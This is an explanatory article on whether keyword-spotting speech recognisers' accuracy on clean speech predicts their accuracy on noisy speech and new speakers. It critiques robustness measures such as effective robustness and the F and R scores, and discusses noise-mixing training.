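| DNN | Fully connected layers that see a few neighbouring time steps, then an average over the clip | 10 |
| DNN-GRU | Fully connected layers, then recurrent layers that read the clip forwards and backwards | 10 |
| CNN | Three layers of convolutions that treat the spectrogram as a picture | 10 |
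| CNN14 | A much deeper convolutional network, with six blocks of two layers | 5 |
| TDNN | Five layers of convolutions along time, with gaps so that later layers cover longer stretches | 5 |

For the first three, they used five layer widths, from a quarter of the usual width to four times it, both with every layer in place and with one removed. They used the same five widths for the TDNN. They built the CNN14 at full, half and quarter width, and built the two narrower versions again with one convolution per block instead of two. The 40 networks range from about 20 thousand to about 37 million parameters.

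Every network trained for 50 passes through the data in batches of 32, with a learning rate that fell steadily from 0.001 to 0.0001. The input was a mel spectrogram, which records the energy in frequency bands spaced roughly to match human hearing, measured every 10 milliseconds. Baranger and Maison also trained the networks on noisy speech and on other input features, but the training on clean speech is the part comparable to the image experiments.

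They then scored the networks on six test sets.

| Test set | What differs from the training data | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands, held-out clips | Nothing (this gives the ID accuracy) | 35 |
| The same clips with noise, from files also used for noisy training | Added noise at 5 dB SNR | 35 |
| The same clips with noise, from other files of the same kind | Added noise at 5 dB SNR | 35 |
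| The same clips with noise from MUSAN, a public collection of music, speech and noise | Added noise at 5 dB SNR, from another source | 35 |
| Common Voice, recordings by volunteers | Speakers, microphones and rooms | 12 |
| Digits from a Texas Instruments corpus | Speakers and recording conditions | 10 |

The difference between the second and third rows matters only for networks trained with noise. The clean training clips contain none of these noise files, so both sets are equally unfamiliar to a network trained only on clean clips.

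### What an R² of 0.71 is worth

Baranger and Maison conclude that accuracy on the line "also appears" in their experiment. The trend was clearest among the thirty best networks and broke down among the weak ones. The number of parameters did not predict a network's performance well, even though the networks varied nearly two-thousandfold in size. This is not surprising, since a network four times as wide is not reliably better at recognising 35 words from 25 hours of speech.

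The breakdown at low accuracy is more surprising, because on CIFAR-10.2 even linear classifiers on raw pixels followed the trend. Removing the ten weakest recognisers narrows the range of accuracies, which by itself tends to lower R². If the trend still looks cleaner without them, those ten must scatter widely around it.

With an R² of 0.71, a network's noisy accuracy typically differs from the fitted line by 54% of the standard deviation in noisy accuracy across networks (the square root of 1 − 0.71). If that standard deviation were 10 points, the typical error would be 5.4 points. With the R² of 0.997 that Miller and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.2, the error would be about half a point.

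If accuracy on clean speech and accuracy in noise both follow bell curves, then at an R² of 0.71, of two randomly chosen networks, the one that is more accurate on clean speech is also more accurate in noise about 82% of the time. At an R² of 0.997, the figure is 98%. At 0.71, a developer who chooses between two recognisers by their clean accuracy will therefore pick the worse one for noise nearly one time in five, and more often when their clean accuracies are close.

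The correlation of 0.71 is uncertain because it comes from only 40 networks. Fisher's transformation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.84. This slightly overstates the precision, because it treats the networks as independent even though ten are versions of one DNN and ten are versions of one CNN. Even so, the top of the interval is well below the correlations above 0.99 that are common for small photographs.

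### Ordinary axes are only part of the difference

Baranger and Maison do not mention probit rescaling, so their R² is not directly comparable with the image values. A relation that is linear on probit axes is curved on ordinary ones.

The bend is probably too small to explain the gap. If eight imaginary recognisers had clean accuracies of 30, 50, 70, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 97.3%, and lay exactly on a probit line of slope 1 through the experiment's best clean and noisy scores (97.3% and 86.8%), their noisy accuracies would be about 9, 21, 39, 51, 59, 68, 80 and 87%. A straight line fitted to these unrescaled percentages has an R² of 0.94, or 0.98 without the two weakest recognisers. The bend would therefore lower R² by only a few hundredths, and the other two or three tenths must come from real scatter or something else in the design.

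The same example does suggest one reason the trend might seem to fail at the low end. Between 30% and 50% clean accuracy, each point gained on clean speech brings about 0.6 points in noise, while near the top it brings about three. Weak networks would therefore fall off a straight line drawn through the strong ones even if the same relationship held for all of them. Replotting the 40 networks on probit axes would show how much of the breakdown this explains, and would need only the accuracies that Baranger and Maison already have.

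Rescaling gives the best networks more influence, so R² could rise or fall depending on how tightly those networks cluster.

### Scatter from chance, and a narrow set of models

Some of the scatter could be due to chance. The versions in the first table above add up to 40, so each configuration was trained only once, without repeat runs from different random starting points. Miller and colleagues also plot single runs, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair. But one unlucky run can matter among 40 models, while it hardly matters among the more than a thousand on some of their plots.

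Repeated runs would also show where the scatter comes from. If five copies of the same CNN differ as much in accuracy on noisy speech as five different architectures do, the scatter is mostly due to chance in training. If the copies cluster and the architectures don't, some architectures cope with noise better than their clean accuracy would suggest. More accurate networks are not necessarily less affected by chance. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) trained image and time-series models from 100 random seeds each and found that the more accurate time-series models varied less from run to run, but it found no significant relation for image classifiers.

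Sampling error from the choice of test clips matters less. Miller and colleagues show it with a 95% interval around each point. The standard Speech Commands test set has about 11,000 clips. If Baranger and Maison used all of them, the standard error is about 0.15 points for an accuracy of 97.3% and about 0.3 points for 86.8%. Errors of this size could reorder the top few recognisers, but they can't produce much scatter among networks that differ by many points. The noisy sets also reuse the clean clips, so a clip that is hard because the speaker mumbled is hard in both. This shared difficulty strengthens the correlation, and the other speech corpora don't have it.

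The 40 models are all neural networks trained with one recipe on all the data, whereas Miller and colleagues also varied the training data and the kind of model. The easiest way to extend the speech results would be to save each network after every pass through the data, which would turn 40 points into 2,000 without training any new networks. Those points would not be independent, but they would show whether a recogniser moves along the line as it learns.

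The type of noise may also explain some of the looseness in the correlation. The spectra of the recorded noises used here lie between those of the white noise and the matched noise in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and the R² of 0.71 lies between that experiment's two R² values. This is consistent with the covariance argument, but many other results would be too, because Baranger and Maison did not include a noise made to match the spectrum of speech.

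### The other speech corpora had fewer words

The correlation was weaker on Common Voice and the Texas Instruments digits than on noisy audio. This may be partly because these two test sets measure something slightly different from the clean test set.

A recogniser trained on Speech Commands chooses among 35 words, but only 12 of them occur in the Common Voice test and 10 in the digits test. The lowest error that any network reached was 0.4% on the digits and 2.7% on the clean Speech Commands clips. At least for the best network, the digits test was easier even though the speakers were unfamiliar.

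By a rough calculation, a shorter word list alone could explain most of the drop in error from 2.7% to 0.4%. If each of the 34 wrong words is equally likely to be chosen over the right one, each contributes about 0.08% to the 2.7% error. When the recogniser has to pick among ten digits, only nine wrong words remain and the error falls to about 0.7%. With 12 words it is about 0.9%. But if the recogniser can still answer with any of its 35 words, list length explains none of the drop, and the digits test is easier only because digits are easier words or the recordings are clearer.

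An easier test would not by itself break the linear relationship. It would raise all the points, perhaps above the diagonal, and leave them in order. The relationship can break when networks make their mistakes on different words. Suppose network A has a 3% error on the 35 words, mostly from mixing up "five" and "nine", and network B has a 4% error, mostly from mixing up "bed" and "bird". A is better on the clean test, but B will be better on the digits, even if both cope equally well with new speakers.

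Errors this low also make networks hard to compare on ordinary axes. Once many networks are above 98% or 99% on the digits, they differ by fractions of a point, and a few misclassified clips can reorder them. The probit scale would spread them out, but their order would still be unreliable without more test clips.

Vision researchers keep the labels the same across datasets. CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 have the same ten classes, for example, and when Miller and colleagues ran ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, they restricted the answers to the matching ImageNet classes. The same approach would work in speech. Researchers could take only the digit clips from the Speech Commands test set, allow only digits as answers, and plot that accuracy against accuracy on the Texas Instruments digits. Until someone does this, neither the weaker relation on the two corpora nor the excellent scores on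 the digits are good evidence of how recognisers handle new speakers.

### Later work

The study seems to have stayed a preprint. dblp's *Lucas Maison*, a bibliography page last updated in November 2025, lists no conference or journal version. The last chapter of Maison's doctoral thesis also shows "how ID and OOD performance are correlated" in keyword models, according to the summary in Avignon University's *[PhD defence] 24/10/2025* (2025). Maison was one of the original experimenters, so the thesis is not an independent check, and no one else appears to have repeated the experiment.

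Two other studies come close to answering this question, and each has something that Baranger and Maison's lacks. In *PatchDSU*, Chernyak, Segal and colleagues (2025) built test sets whose labels nearly match those of the Speech Commands version with ten command words, a class for unknown words and a class for silence. They used automatic alignment to find the same command words in LibriSpeech (read speech) and TED-LIUM (recordings of TED talks), and cut them out as clips. They dropped clips longer than a second and classes with fewer than 20 examples, which left 11 classes for LibriSpeech and 8 for TED-LIUM. The match is imperfect because the "unknown" class contains different words from the original one and some classes are much larger than others.

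The three collections have their energy in noticeably different frequency ranges, averaged over all the test clips of the word "right". Chernyak and colleagues used these sets to compare training methods. Their own method randomly perturbs the average and spread of the signal within small patches of the spectrogram, to teach the network to tolerate such changes. It and the method it extends beat the alternatives in most cases. But they ran every method on a single architecture, ResNet-15, so their results can't show whether accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data follows a line across architectures. Running Baranger and Maison's 40 networks on these sets would be a much fairer test of new speakers than the digits.

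Kucharski (2026), in *Google Speech Commands benchmarks tests with new dataset extension*, tested four public keyword-spotting frameworks on both the original test and a new set of 3,710 recordings. The new set has 106 non-native English speakers, recorded under controlled conditions at Wrocław University of Science and Technology. Most of the models did well on the new recordings, and the Keyword Transformer models did best, but older, plain neural networks lost a lot of accuracy.

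Kucharski takes the losses as a sign that the older networks are sensitive to changes in the sound. They may be, but a linear trend between accuracy on the old and new voices would produce the same pattern if those networks were also weaker on the original test. On the CIFAR-10.2 line, weaker networks lose more points than stronger ones without being any less robust than their accuracy predicts. Plotting every model's accuracy on the new voices against its accuracy on the old ones would help distinguish the two explanations by showing whether the older networks fall below the trend that the others set.

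## How can a gain in robustness be told apart from a gain in accuracy?

The size of a drop in accuracy alone can't show whether Kucharski's older networks were less robust or just less accurate overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical classifiers. One is right on 80% of familiar images and 75% of shifted ones, and the other on 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests but loses 14 points, while the first loses 5.

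They would call the first classifier more robust. A company choosing a recogniser for a car would still take the second, because it is one percentage point more accurate under the shift. Robustness in this sense means doing well under the shift for a model with a given accuracy on familiar data, so a robust model can still be a poor choice.

### Effective and relative robustness

Effective robustness, written ρ, compares a model's OOD accuracy with what ordinary models of the same ID accuracy reach:

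ρ = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy).

The baseline β is the line from the scatter plot, and Taori and colleagues compute it as follows.

1. Keep only "standard" models, which means models trained on the usual data with no method meant to improve robustness. Of their 204 image classifiers, 78 qualified.
2. Convert both accuracies of each standard model to the logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fit a straight line.
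3. For any other model, convert its ID accuracy, read the expected OOD value off the line and convert that back to a percentage.
4. Subtract the result from the model's actual OOD accuracy.

If the fit included the robust models, they would pull the line up towards themselves and hide part of their own advantage.

Whether the second imaginary classifier does better or worse under the shift than ordinary classifiers with the same ID accuracy depends on the line. On the probit line of slope 0.7 from the Gaussian model, ordinary classifiers with 80% and 90% ID accuracy reach 72.2% and 81.5% under the shift, so ρ is +2.8 points for the first imaginary classifier and −5.5 for the second. On the line of slope 0.5, ordinary classifiers reach 66.3% and 73.9%, so ρ is +8.7 and +2.1. The first imaginary classifier has the higher ρ on any line that rises by more than one point between 80% and 90% ID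 accuracy.

Relative robustness, written τ, measures what an intervention does to the OOD accuracy of one particular model:

τ = OOD accuracy with the intervention − OOD accuracy without it.

Taori and colleagues consider an intervention useful only if both ρ and τ are positive. More training data of the same kind typically gives a positive τ and a ρ of about zero. When they trained networks on subsets of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second of the data, accuracy changed but ρ on ImageNet-V2 did not.

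Conversely, a model can have a positive ρ and a negative τ, as some networks do after adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to fool the network. Taori and colleagues tested such networks on video, counting an answer as wrong if the network misclassified any of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. Among variants of the ResNet-50, the adversarially trained ones had an average ρ of +4.3 points, but their accuracy on this test was 8.5 points below that of the ordinary ResNet-50. They did better under the shift than their accuracy without it would predict, but the training had lowered that accuracy so much that they still did worse than the ordinary network.

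A value of ρ also applies to only one shift. A ResNet-50 trained on images with added Gaussian noise had a ρ of 3.6 and a τ of 4.0 on frames from one video collection, but a ρ of only 0.2 on ImageNet-V2. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness to artificial corruptions such as noise and blur had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. If speech behaves similarly, a recogniser that lies well above the line in added noise may lie close to it for new speakers.

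### The F and R scores

Baranger and Maison took a different route for their command recognisers. They trained the same 40 networks under several conditions and compared each network with its own clean-trained version. Let x and y be the ID and OOD accuracies of a clean-trained network, as fractions, and x′ and y′ those of the same network under another training condition. With N = 40 networks, the F score, which they call "Fairness", is

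F = (1/N) Σ [(x′ − x) + (y′ − y)].

F is the ID gain plus the OOD gain, averaged over networks, so an F of 0.18 means that the two gains add up to 18 percentage points on average. The name does not refer to fairness between groups of people.

The R score, for "Robustness", starts from the distance between a network's dot on the scatter plot and the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal:

d = |x − y| / √2, and R = (1/N) Σ (d / d′) − 1.

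The √2 comes from measuring perpendicular distance. It appears in both d and d′ and cancels, so R depends only on the gap between the two accuracies before and after. R is 1 if the gap halves in every network and −0.5 if it doubles in every network.

The table shows all the measures for four invented recognisers. Each is a retrained version of a baseline network that has 90% accuracy on clean speech and 81.5% in noise. The baseline lies exactly on the line of slope 0.7. ρ and τ are in percentage points.

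| Network | Clean | Noisy | ρ | τ | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better trained | 97% | 90.6% | 0 | +9.1 | +0.161 | 0.33 |
| Sturdier | 90% | 88% | +6.5 | +6.5 | +0.065 | 3.25 |
| Traded | 86% | 85% | +7.5 | +3.5 | −0.005 | 7.5 |
| Damaged | 70% | 69% | +4.7 | −12.5 | −0.325 | 7.5 |

The damaged network is worse than the baseline by 20 points on clean speech and 12.5 points in noise, yet it shares the highest R in the table. Its gap between quiet and noise is only one point because it fails nearly as often in quiet. The damage is clear from its F of −0.325, which is a very large loss. It would not be clear from effective robustness alone, so τ is also needed.

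### Climbing the line changes R

The better trained network has only moved up the line, as a network would after more training on the same kind of clips, so its ρ is zero. But the gap narrows from 8.5 to 6.4 points, so R is 0.33, and F is also positive. Someone who reads R and F together, as Baranger and Maison intend, would conclude that the network has become both more accurate and more robust.

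This happens because the usual line is not parallel to the diagonal. On the line of slope 0.7, the gap is zero at 50% ID accuracy, widens to about 8.5 points at 88%, and then shrinks. When a network improves from 70% to 80% along this line, its gap grows from 5.7 to 7.8 points and its R is −0.27, which counts as a loss of robustness. The same kind of improvement above 88% counts as a gain.

Any measure built on the plain gap has this problem, and such measures are common. For example, *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (2025) reports ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy as a complement to OOD accuracy. For transcription, *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR* (2024) uses the rise in WER from clean to noisy speech.

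Real models can behave like the damaged network. *Noise Injection* (2025) compares models trained with and without added noise on small datasets, and treats a smaller gap as better generalisation. In one of its runs, adding noise cut the gap in AUROC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) from 0.233 to 0.077. ID AUROC fell from 0.895 to 0.790, while OOD AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.713. About two-thirds of the narrowing therefore came from the model getting worse on familiar data, and about one-third from the OOD gain.

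### Gaps near zero

R is an average of ratios, and a ratio becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero. In Baranger and Maison's results, training with vehicle and motor noise gave an R of 30.41 and an F of −0.06 on the Common Voice recordings. The two other kinds of noisy training gave R values of 0.90 and 2.20 on the same recordings.

An R of 30.41 means that the 40 ratios add up to about 1,256. Suppose 39 of the networks had halved their gap. Their ratios would add up to 78, so the last network's ratio would have to be 1,178. If its gap had been five points before, it would now be 0.004 points, which is less than the effect of a single clip on accuracy in a clean test set of 11,000. A gap that small is a coincidence that a slightly different set of test clips would remove. The actual ratios may be less extreme, with several networks having gaps close to zero, but at least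 one ratio must be above 31.

The F of −0.06 means that the two accuracies together fell by six points on average. Baranger and Maison interpret the positive R scores on Common Voice as showing that the networks are more robust overall, despite slightly lower accuracies. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar speakers may well have narrowed in most networks, but the figure of 30.41 does not measure by how much.

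Averaging ratios also biases R upwards when nothing has changed overall. If one network halves its gap and another with the same gap doubles it, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, their mean is 1.25, and R is 0.25. Dividing the average gap before by the average gap after would avoid most of the trouble, since a single tiny gap barely affects an average of 40 gaps.

Because d is an absolute value, R treats equal accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data as the ideal, and a network that does better on unfamiliar data counts as imperfect. This can happen on an easier test such as the Texas Instruments digits. Suppose a network has 96% accuracy on the clean clips and 98% on the digits, and a change in training raises the digits to 99% while the clean clips stay at 96%. The gap grows from two points to three, so R is −0.33 even though accuracy has not fallen on either test. Baranger and Maison advise caution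 about the negative R scores on the digits because accuracy there was already very high, and the absolute value is a second reason for caution.

Taori and colleagues support using the diagonal, where accuracy is equal on both test sets, as the ideal by choosing natural shifts whose labels people had checked. They also cite evidence that people do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. Nobody has done the same for these speech test sets, and at 5 dB SNR some clips may be impossible for anyone to understand.

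### What F leaves out

Because F adds two gains, a reader can't tell where an improvement came from. An F of 0.10 could mean a gain of ten points in noise alone, a gain of ten points on clean speech alone, or a gain of 15 points in noise and a loss of five on clean speech. A developer would make quite different decisions in each case.

Some of this can be recovered. For a given training condition, the ID gain is the same whichever OOD test set is used, so the difference between two F scores is the difference between two OOD gains. Training with vehicle and motor noise gave an F of 0.18 on noise from the training files and 0.05 on noise from MUSAN, the public collection. The gain in accuracy was 13 points larger in the noise the networks had trained on. If the average ID gain were reported with the F scores, every OOD gain could be calculated.

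### The case for F and R

The two scores have the advantage of needing no fitted line, so they don't depend on the choice of baseline models. This matters here because Baranger and Maison's clean-trained networks follow their line so loosely that a ρ of three points for a single network could easily be scatter. On CIFAR-10.2, where networks follow the line much more closely, three points would be striking.

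Comparing each network with its own clean-trained version also removes many differences between architectures, and averaging over 40 pairs reduces random variation between training runs. Baranger and Maison say they summarize the results this way because 40 pairs of accuracies for every condition are overwhelming to read and partly noise.

For one network with a known baseline, F and R together determine the two new accuracies, except for which is larger, because F gives their sum and R gives the size of their difference. In the table, the traded network's F of −0.005 means the accuracies add up to 171 points, and its R of 7.5 means they are one point apart, so one is 86% and the other 85%. In practice, averaging the scores over 40 networks makes it impossible to recover each network's accuracies. The more serious problem for this question is that F and R contain no information about what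 ordinary networks do, so they cannot show whether a network has left the line.

### Which models draw the line?

Effective robustness also has weaknesses. It needs a baseline, and the result can change with the models used to set that baseline. In an example from vision, *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) trained small image networks to copy the attention maps of a pretrained network, which record the parts of an image that each part draws on. It measured robustness as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. Across 15 networks, this ratio correlated almost perfectly with the number of passes through the data before training stopped (r = 0.978).

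Ponnock then recomputed the result using height above a fitted probit line. The correlation became negative, between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which models were used to fit the line. Networks that trained longer gained OOD accuracy, but less than the line predicted from their ID gains. The result of a second comparison, between networks that copied attention maps and networks that started from the pretrained weights, reversed for two of the three random seeds.

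The ratio has the same fault as R. Along the line of slope 0.7, it rises from 0.906 at 90% ID accuracy to 0.934 at 97%, without any effective robustness. The fitted line may also be unreliable. Ponnock had 24 models, all with ID accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%, and considers this too few models and too narrow a range for a proper fit. The direction of the effect was the same with every usable set of baseline models, but its size varied.

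The two measures agree when two networks have the same ID accuracy, because β is then the same for both and the difference between their values of ρ is just the difference between their OOD accuracies. Comparing such networks therefore requires no line. Ponnock saved every network after every five passes through the data and compared saved versions whose ID accuracies matched, mostly to within a few tenths of a point. Speech researchers could do this for clean-trained and noise-trained recognisers with little extra work, but only where the two sets of ID accuracies overlap.

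A straight line can also be the wrong shape for β. Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend when they plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, against accuracy on ImageNet. Models weaker than the ResNet-50 score near chance on ImageNet-A, while stronger ones gain at least eight points there for each point they gain on ImageNet. Taori's group fitted two lines, because with only one, an effect of how the test set was made would have counted as robustness in the best models.

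### Which test set counts as familiar?

A harder problem arises when models are trained on different data. Fang and colleagues credited the robustness of CLIP and similar models to the variety of the captioned web images used to train them. But the study measured ρ with ImageNet as the only familiar test set, and ImageNet is not the familiar test set for a model trained on other data.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, show that the choice of reference test can reverse which models look more robust. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of photographs with text, and used ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models lie mostly above the ImageNet models when the horizontal axis shows ImageNet accuracy, but mostly below them when it shows accuracy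 on held-out YFCC images. A model scores relatively low on a reference test that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts low OOD accuracy for it, and its actual OOD accuracy looks impressive by comparison.

Their remedy is to use both reference tests at once. If x and y are now a model's accuracies on the two familiar test sets, the baseline becomes

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b,

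which is a plane instead of a line. Effective robustness is the height above the plane. Models trained on mixtures of the two datasets help to fix its position.

The apparent gains mostly vanish with two references. Average ρ across four shifted test sets fell from 5.96 points to about zero for 14 models trained on LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web, and from 2.59 to 0.77 for the YFCC models. The predictions also improved in some cases. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, the average error for the ImageNet and LAION models fell from 9.23 points with one reference to 1.32 with two.

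Some of that shrinkage is built in, because the plane is fitted to the same models it is tested on and has an extra weight that can absorb differences between them. Models left out of the fit provide better evidence. Shi and colleagues downloaded larger LAION-trained models from another project, and the average ρ of these models fell from 22.59 to 1.30. On ImageNet-R, however, 7.49 points remained.

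Shi and colleagues disagree with Fang and colleagues partly about what "robustness" should mean. Both groups accept that models trained on varied web images lose less accuracy on many shifted tests than ImageNet models of equal ImageNet accuracy. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the web-trained models having seen more kinds of image, and they control for it. That exposure is useful to anyone choosing a model, whether or not it counts as robustness. But anyone claiming that a training method makes models robust needs the control, because any method might have gained the same advantage from the same data.

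Shi and colleagues acknowledge limits to their method. It requires full knowledge of the training data, which developers of large models often keep private. It also assumes that the two familiar test sets resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted one. That is doubtful for web collections, which may include the kinds of sketches and artwork found in the "unfamiliar" tests. For models trained on a single dataset, they recommend also using the older version, which has one reference test, because the two versions don't always rank models alike.

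The same applies to noisy speech. Baranger and Maison mixed noise into every training clip for their noise-trained networks, at SNRs from −5 to 25 dB. The clean test set matches the training data of the clean-trained networks but not that of the noise-trained ones, just as ImageNet doesn't match the training data of a YFCC model. A line through the clean-trained networks may therefore overstate what noisy training achieves. The two-reference version would use accuracy on clean clips as x, accuracy in the training noise as y, and MUSAN noise or new speakers as the shifted test. Any improvement in the training noise itself would then count as ordinary accuracy. This suits a researcher who wants to know whether the improvement transfers to other conditions, but it doesn't help a company whose cars produce exactly that noise.

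### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Newer proposals mostly replace the single number with more detailed results. *CNS-Bench* (2025) applies shifts such as snow or a cartoon style to images at increasing strength and records where each classifier begins to fail. It also notes that larger models are more robust partly because their ID accuracy is higher, so grading the shifts by strength does not remove the confusion between robustness and accuracy. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) tests driving systems with one, two or three conditions changed at a time, such as night and snow together, and reports the full set of results. A speech version would test at several SNRs and then combine noise with new speakers. Baranger and Maison tested only at 5 dB and did not combine the two.

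*ControlledShifts* (2026), on predicting the paths of moving objects, divides a reference model's error by the tested model's error on each shifted test and averages the ratios over shifts. For one of its two scores, the reference is the same model trained without the shift between training and test data. This is useful because part of any drop in accuracy comes from the test being harder for every model. A recogniser trained in car noise would show how much accuracy is attainable there, and one trained on clean speech could be compared with it instead of with the diagonal. Averaging ratios carries the risk already seen in R, although errors on hard tests are rarely close to zero.

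### What a careful report should print

None of these measures is sufficient alone, but a speech study could cover the main gaps with few extra numbers:

- both accuracies of every network under every training condition, with a scatter plot on probit or logit axes;
- the average change in ID accuracy and the average change in OOD accuracy as separate figures (the second is the average τ);
- ρ for each shifted test set, with the baseline models, the reference test and the typical distance of baseline models from the line;
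- the average gap in percentage points before and after, in place of an average of ratios;
- where accuracies overlap, a comparison of networks with equal ID accuracy.

A study should also report the uncertainty of ρ, which comes from both the choice of baseline models and the choice of test data. Taori and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of their baseline models and refitted the line to each, which shows how far the line might move. Ponnock resampled the test images, using the same draw for every model so that an unusually hard image affected all of them alike. A study with 40 networks and one set of test clips would need both kinds of resampling.

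The separate changes in clean and noisy accuracy matter most for a network like the traded one. Its ρ and τ are both positive, but it lost four points on clean speech to gain 3.5 in noise. If drivers and people in quiet rooms use the same recogniser, this network gets more commands right than the baseline only when more than about 53% of all commands come from cars.

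## What does training on noisy speech do to the relation?

Mixing noise into the training recordings is the usual way to prepare a recogniser for a noisy place such as a car. When Baranger and Maison did this with their 40 command networks, accuracy in noise rose sharply and the networks fell much closer to a line. The gain was largest in the kind of noise used in training. The networks mostly did worse on new speakers than before.

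### Two techniques with one name

Researchers call this mixing "noise-aware training", but the name first referred to another technique. In *An Investigation of Deep Neural Networks for Noise Robust Speech Recognition*, Seltzer, Yu and Wang (2013) gave a transcription network information about the acoustic environment along with the speech. On Aurora 4, a standard test of transcription in noise, this technique combined with dropout (which switches off random units during training) beat the best earlier result by a relative 7.5%.

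The extra input is an estimate of the background noise, for example its level in each frequency band. The network can learn from it to give less weight to bands where the background is loud. With mixing alone, the network receives only the noisy recording and must learn from many examples which parts of a word remain recognizable in noise. Developers can use both, and a 2026 experiment on drones, described below, compares mixing with and without the estimate.

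### Mixing at a chosen SNR

To mix noise at a chosen SNR, a program scales the noise and adds it to the speech. PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.add_noise*, the manual page for a widely used audio function, gives the formula. If x is the list of speech samples and n a list of noise samples of the same length, the mixture is

y = x + a·n, with a = √( (‖x‖² / ‖n‖²) · 10^(−SNR/10) ),

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared samples, or the energy of the clip.

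Suppose a one-second clip of "stop" has an energy of 40, a one-second stretch of engine noise has an energy of 160, and the target is 5 dB. The noise is then scaled by a = √(40/160 × 10^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.28. The scaled noise has an energy of about 12.6, roughly a third of the speech energy, as it should be at 5 dB. At −5 dB, a would be 0.89, and at 25 dB it would be 0.028, so the noise amplitude is about 32 times larger at the bottom of this range than at the top.

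The formula uses the energy of the whole clip, so two clips with the same SNR can sound very different. An engine spreads its energy evenly over a one-second clip. If a gunshot puts all its energy into a tenth of a second, it is ten times as strong during that time as its average over the clip, so a clip at 5 dB overall is at about −5 dB during the shot and clean the rest of the time. If the word fills only half the clip, it is about 8 dB above steady noise in a 5 dB mixture. Some researchers measure speech energy only while someone is speaking, so when a clip has pauses, their 5 dB version is noisier than the one this formula gives.

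### Forty networks trained in noise

Baranger and Maison used a private collection of ten recordings of vehicles and motors, each several minutes long, and nine impulsive sounds (explosions and gunshots). For each of about 90,000 training clips, they picked a random stretch of each kind and a random SNR between −5 and 25 dB. They then made three noisy versions of the training set, one with vehicle noise, one with impulsive noise and one with both. The combined version reuses the same stretches and SNRs, so differences between the three sets come from the kind of noise and not from the random choices.

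For comparison, they also trained the networks with SpecAugment, which adds no noise but hides random blocks of time and frequency in the spectrogram and, in this version, changes the speed of the speech.

The table gives the lowest error that any network reached on each test set.

| Test set | Best clean-trained | Best noise-trained | Rough ρ, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean held-out clips | 2.7% | 2.1% | |
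| Noise from the training files | 13.2% | 4.8% | +6.3 |
| Noise from other files of the same kind | 15.0% | 5.5% | +7.2 |
| MUSAN noise | 12.5% | 6.1% | +4.3 |
| Texas Instruments digits | 0.4% | 0.5% | −0.2 |
| Common Voice | 2.8% | 5.4% | −3.2 |

The last column estimates effective robustness from these error rates. Each estimate is the best noise-trained score minus the accuracy that clean-trained networks would have at 97.9% clean accuracy if they followed a probit line of slope 1 through their best scores. Each score is the best of many on its own test set, so two scores in one row may come from different architectures. The estimates are therefore useful for little more than comparing shifts.

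The error falls by nearly two-thirds in the familiar kind of noise and by half in MUSAN noise. Better clean accuracy explains very little of this, because the clean error fell by only 0.6 points. On Common Voice, where the speakers, rooms and microphones are new, the error nearly doubles. That test has about 28,000 clips, so the increase can't be due to chance in which clips were chosen. The change on the digits is about four clips out of 4,000, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

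Baranger and Maison don't explain the loss on Common Voice. One possible reason is that a new room or microphone filters the speech, strengthening some frequencies and weakening others, while the training only added sound. The networks may also have learned to ignore faint details that noise usually covers but that may help with unfamiliar voices. A third possibility is that the networks saw too few nearly clean clips, because every clip in the noisy sets had noise added, some of it louder than the speech. Retraining with half the clips left clean would easily test the third explanation.

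### Which noise helped most?

The F and R scores summarise the same experiment over all 40 networks. Each cell gives F, the summed gain in clean and shifted accuracy, followed by R, the reduction in the gap between the two accuracies.

| Training | Training noise files | Same kind, other files | MUSAN | Digits | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecAugment | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.03 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.43 | 0.006 / −0.07 |
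| Vehicle noise | 0.18 / 3.05 | 0.18 / 2.44 | 0.05 / 0.77 | −0.03 / −0.12 | −0.06 / 30.41 |
| Impulsive noise | 0.12 / 1.23 | 0.11 / 0.91 | −0.008 / 0.15 | −0.02 / −0.16 | −0.05 / 0.90 |
| Both | 0.16 / 4.38 | 0.15 / 2.95 | 0.01 / 0.65 | −0.05 / −0.27 | −0.09 / 2.20 |

Baranger and Maison's scores only partly support their conclusion that training on both kinds of noise beats training on either alone, and that either beats SpecAugment. By F, vehicle noise alone beats the combination on all five test sets. By R, the combination wins on the two sets with the familiar kind of noise and loses on MUSAN. SpecAugment has a higher F on MUSAN than impulsive noise or the combination, and it is the only method whose F is never negative. These results give little reason to prefer the combination to vehicle noise when the expected noise is unpredictable.

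They also write that the networks do best on noise from the training files, next best on other files of the same kind, and worst on MUSAN, however they are trained. The best noise-trained scores follow this order, but the best clean-trained scores do not, with a lower error on MUSAN (12.5%) than on the other two (13.2% and 15.0%).

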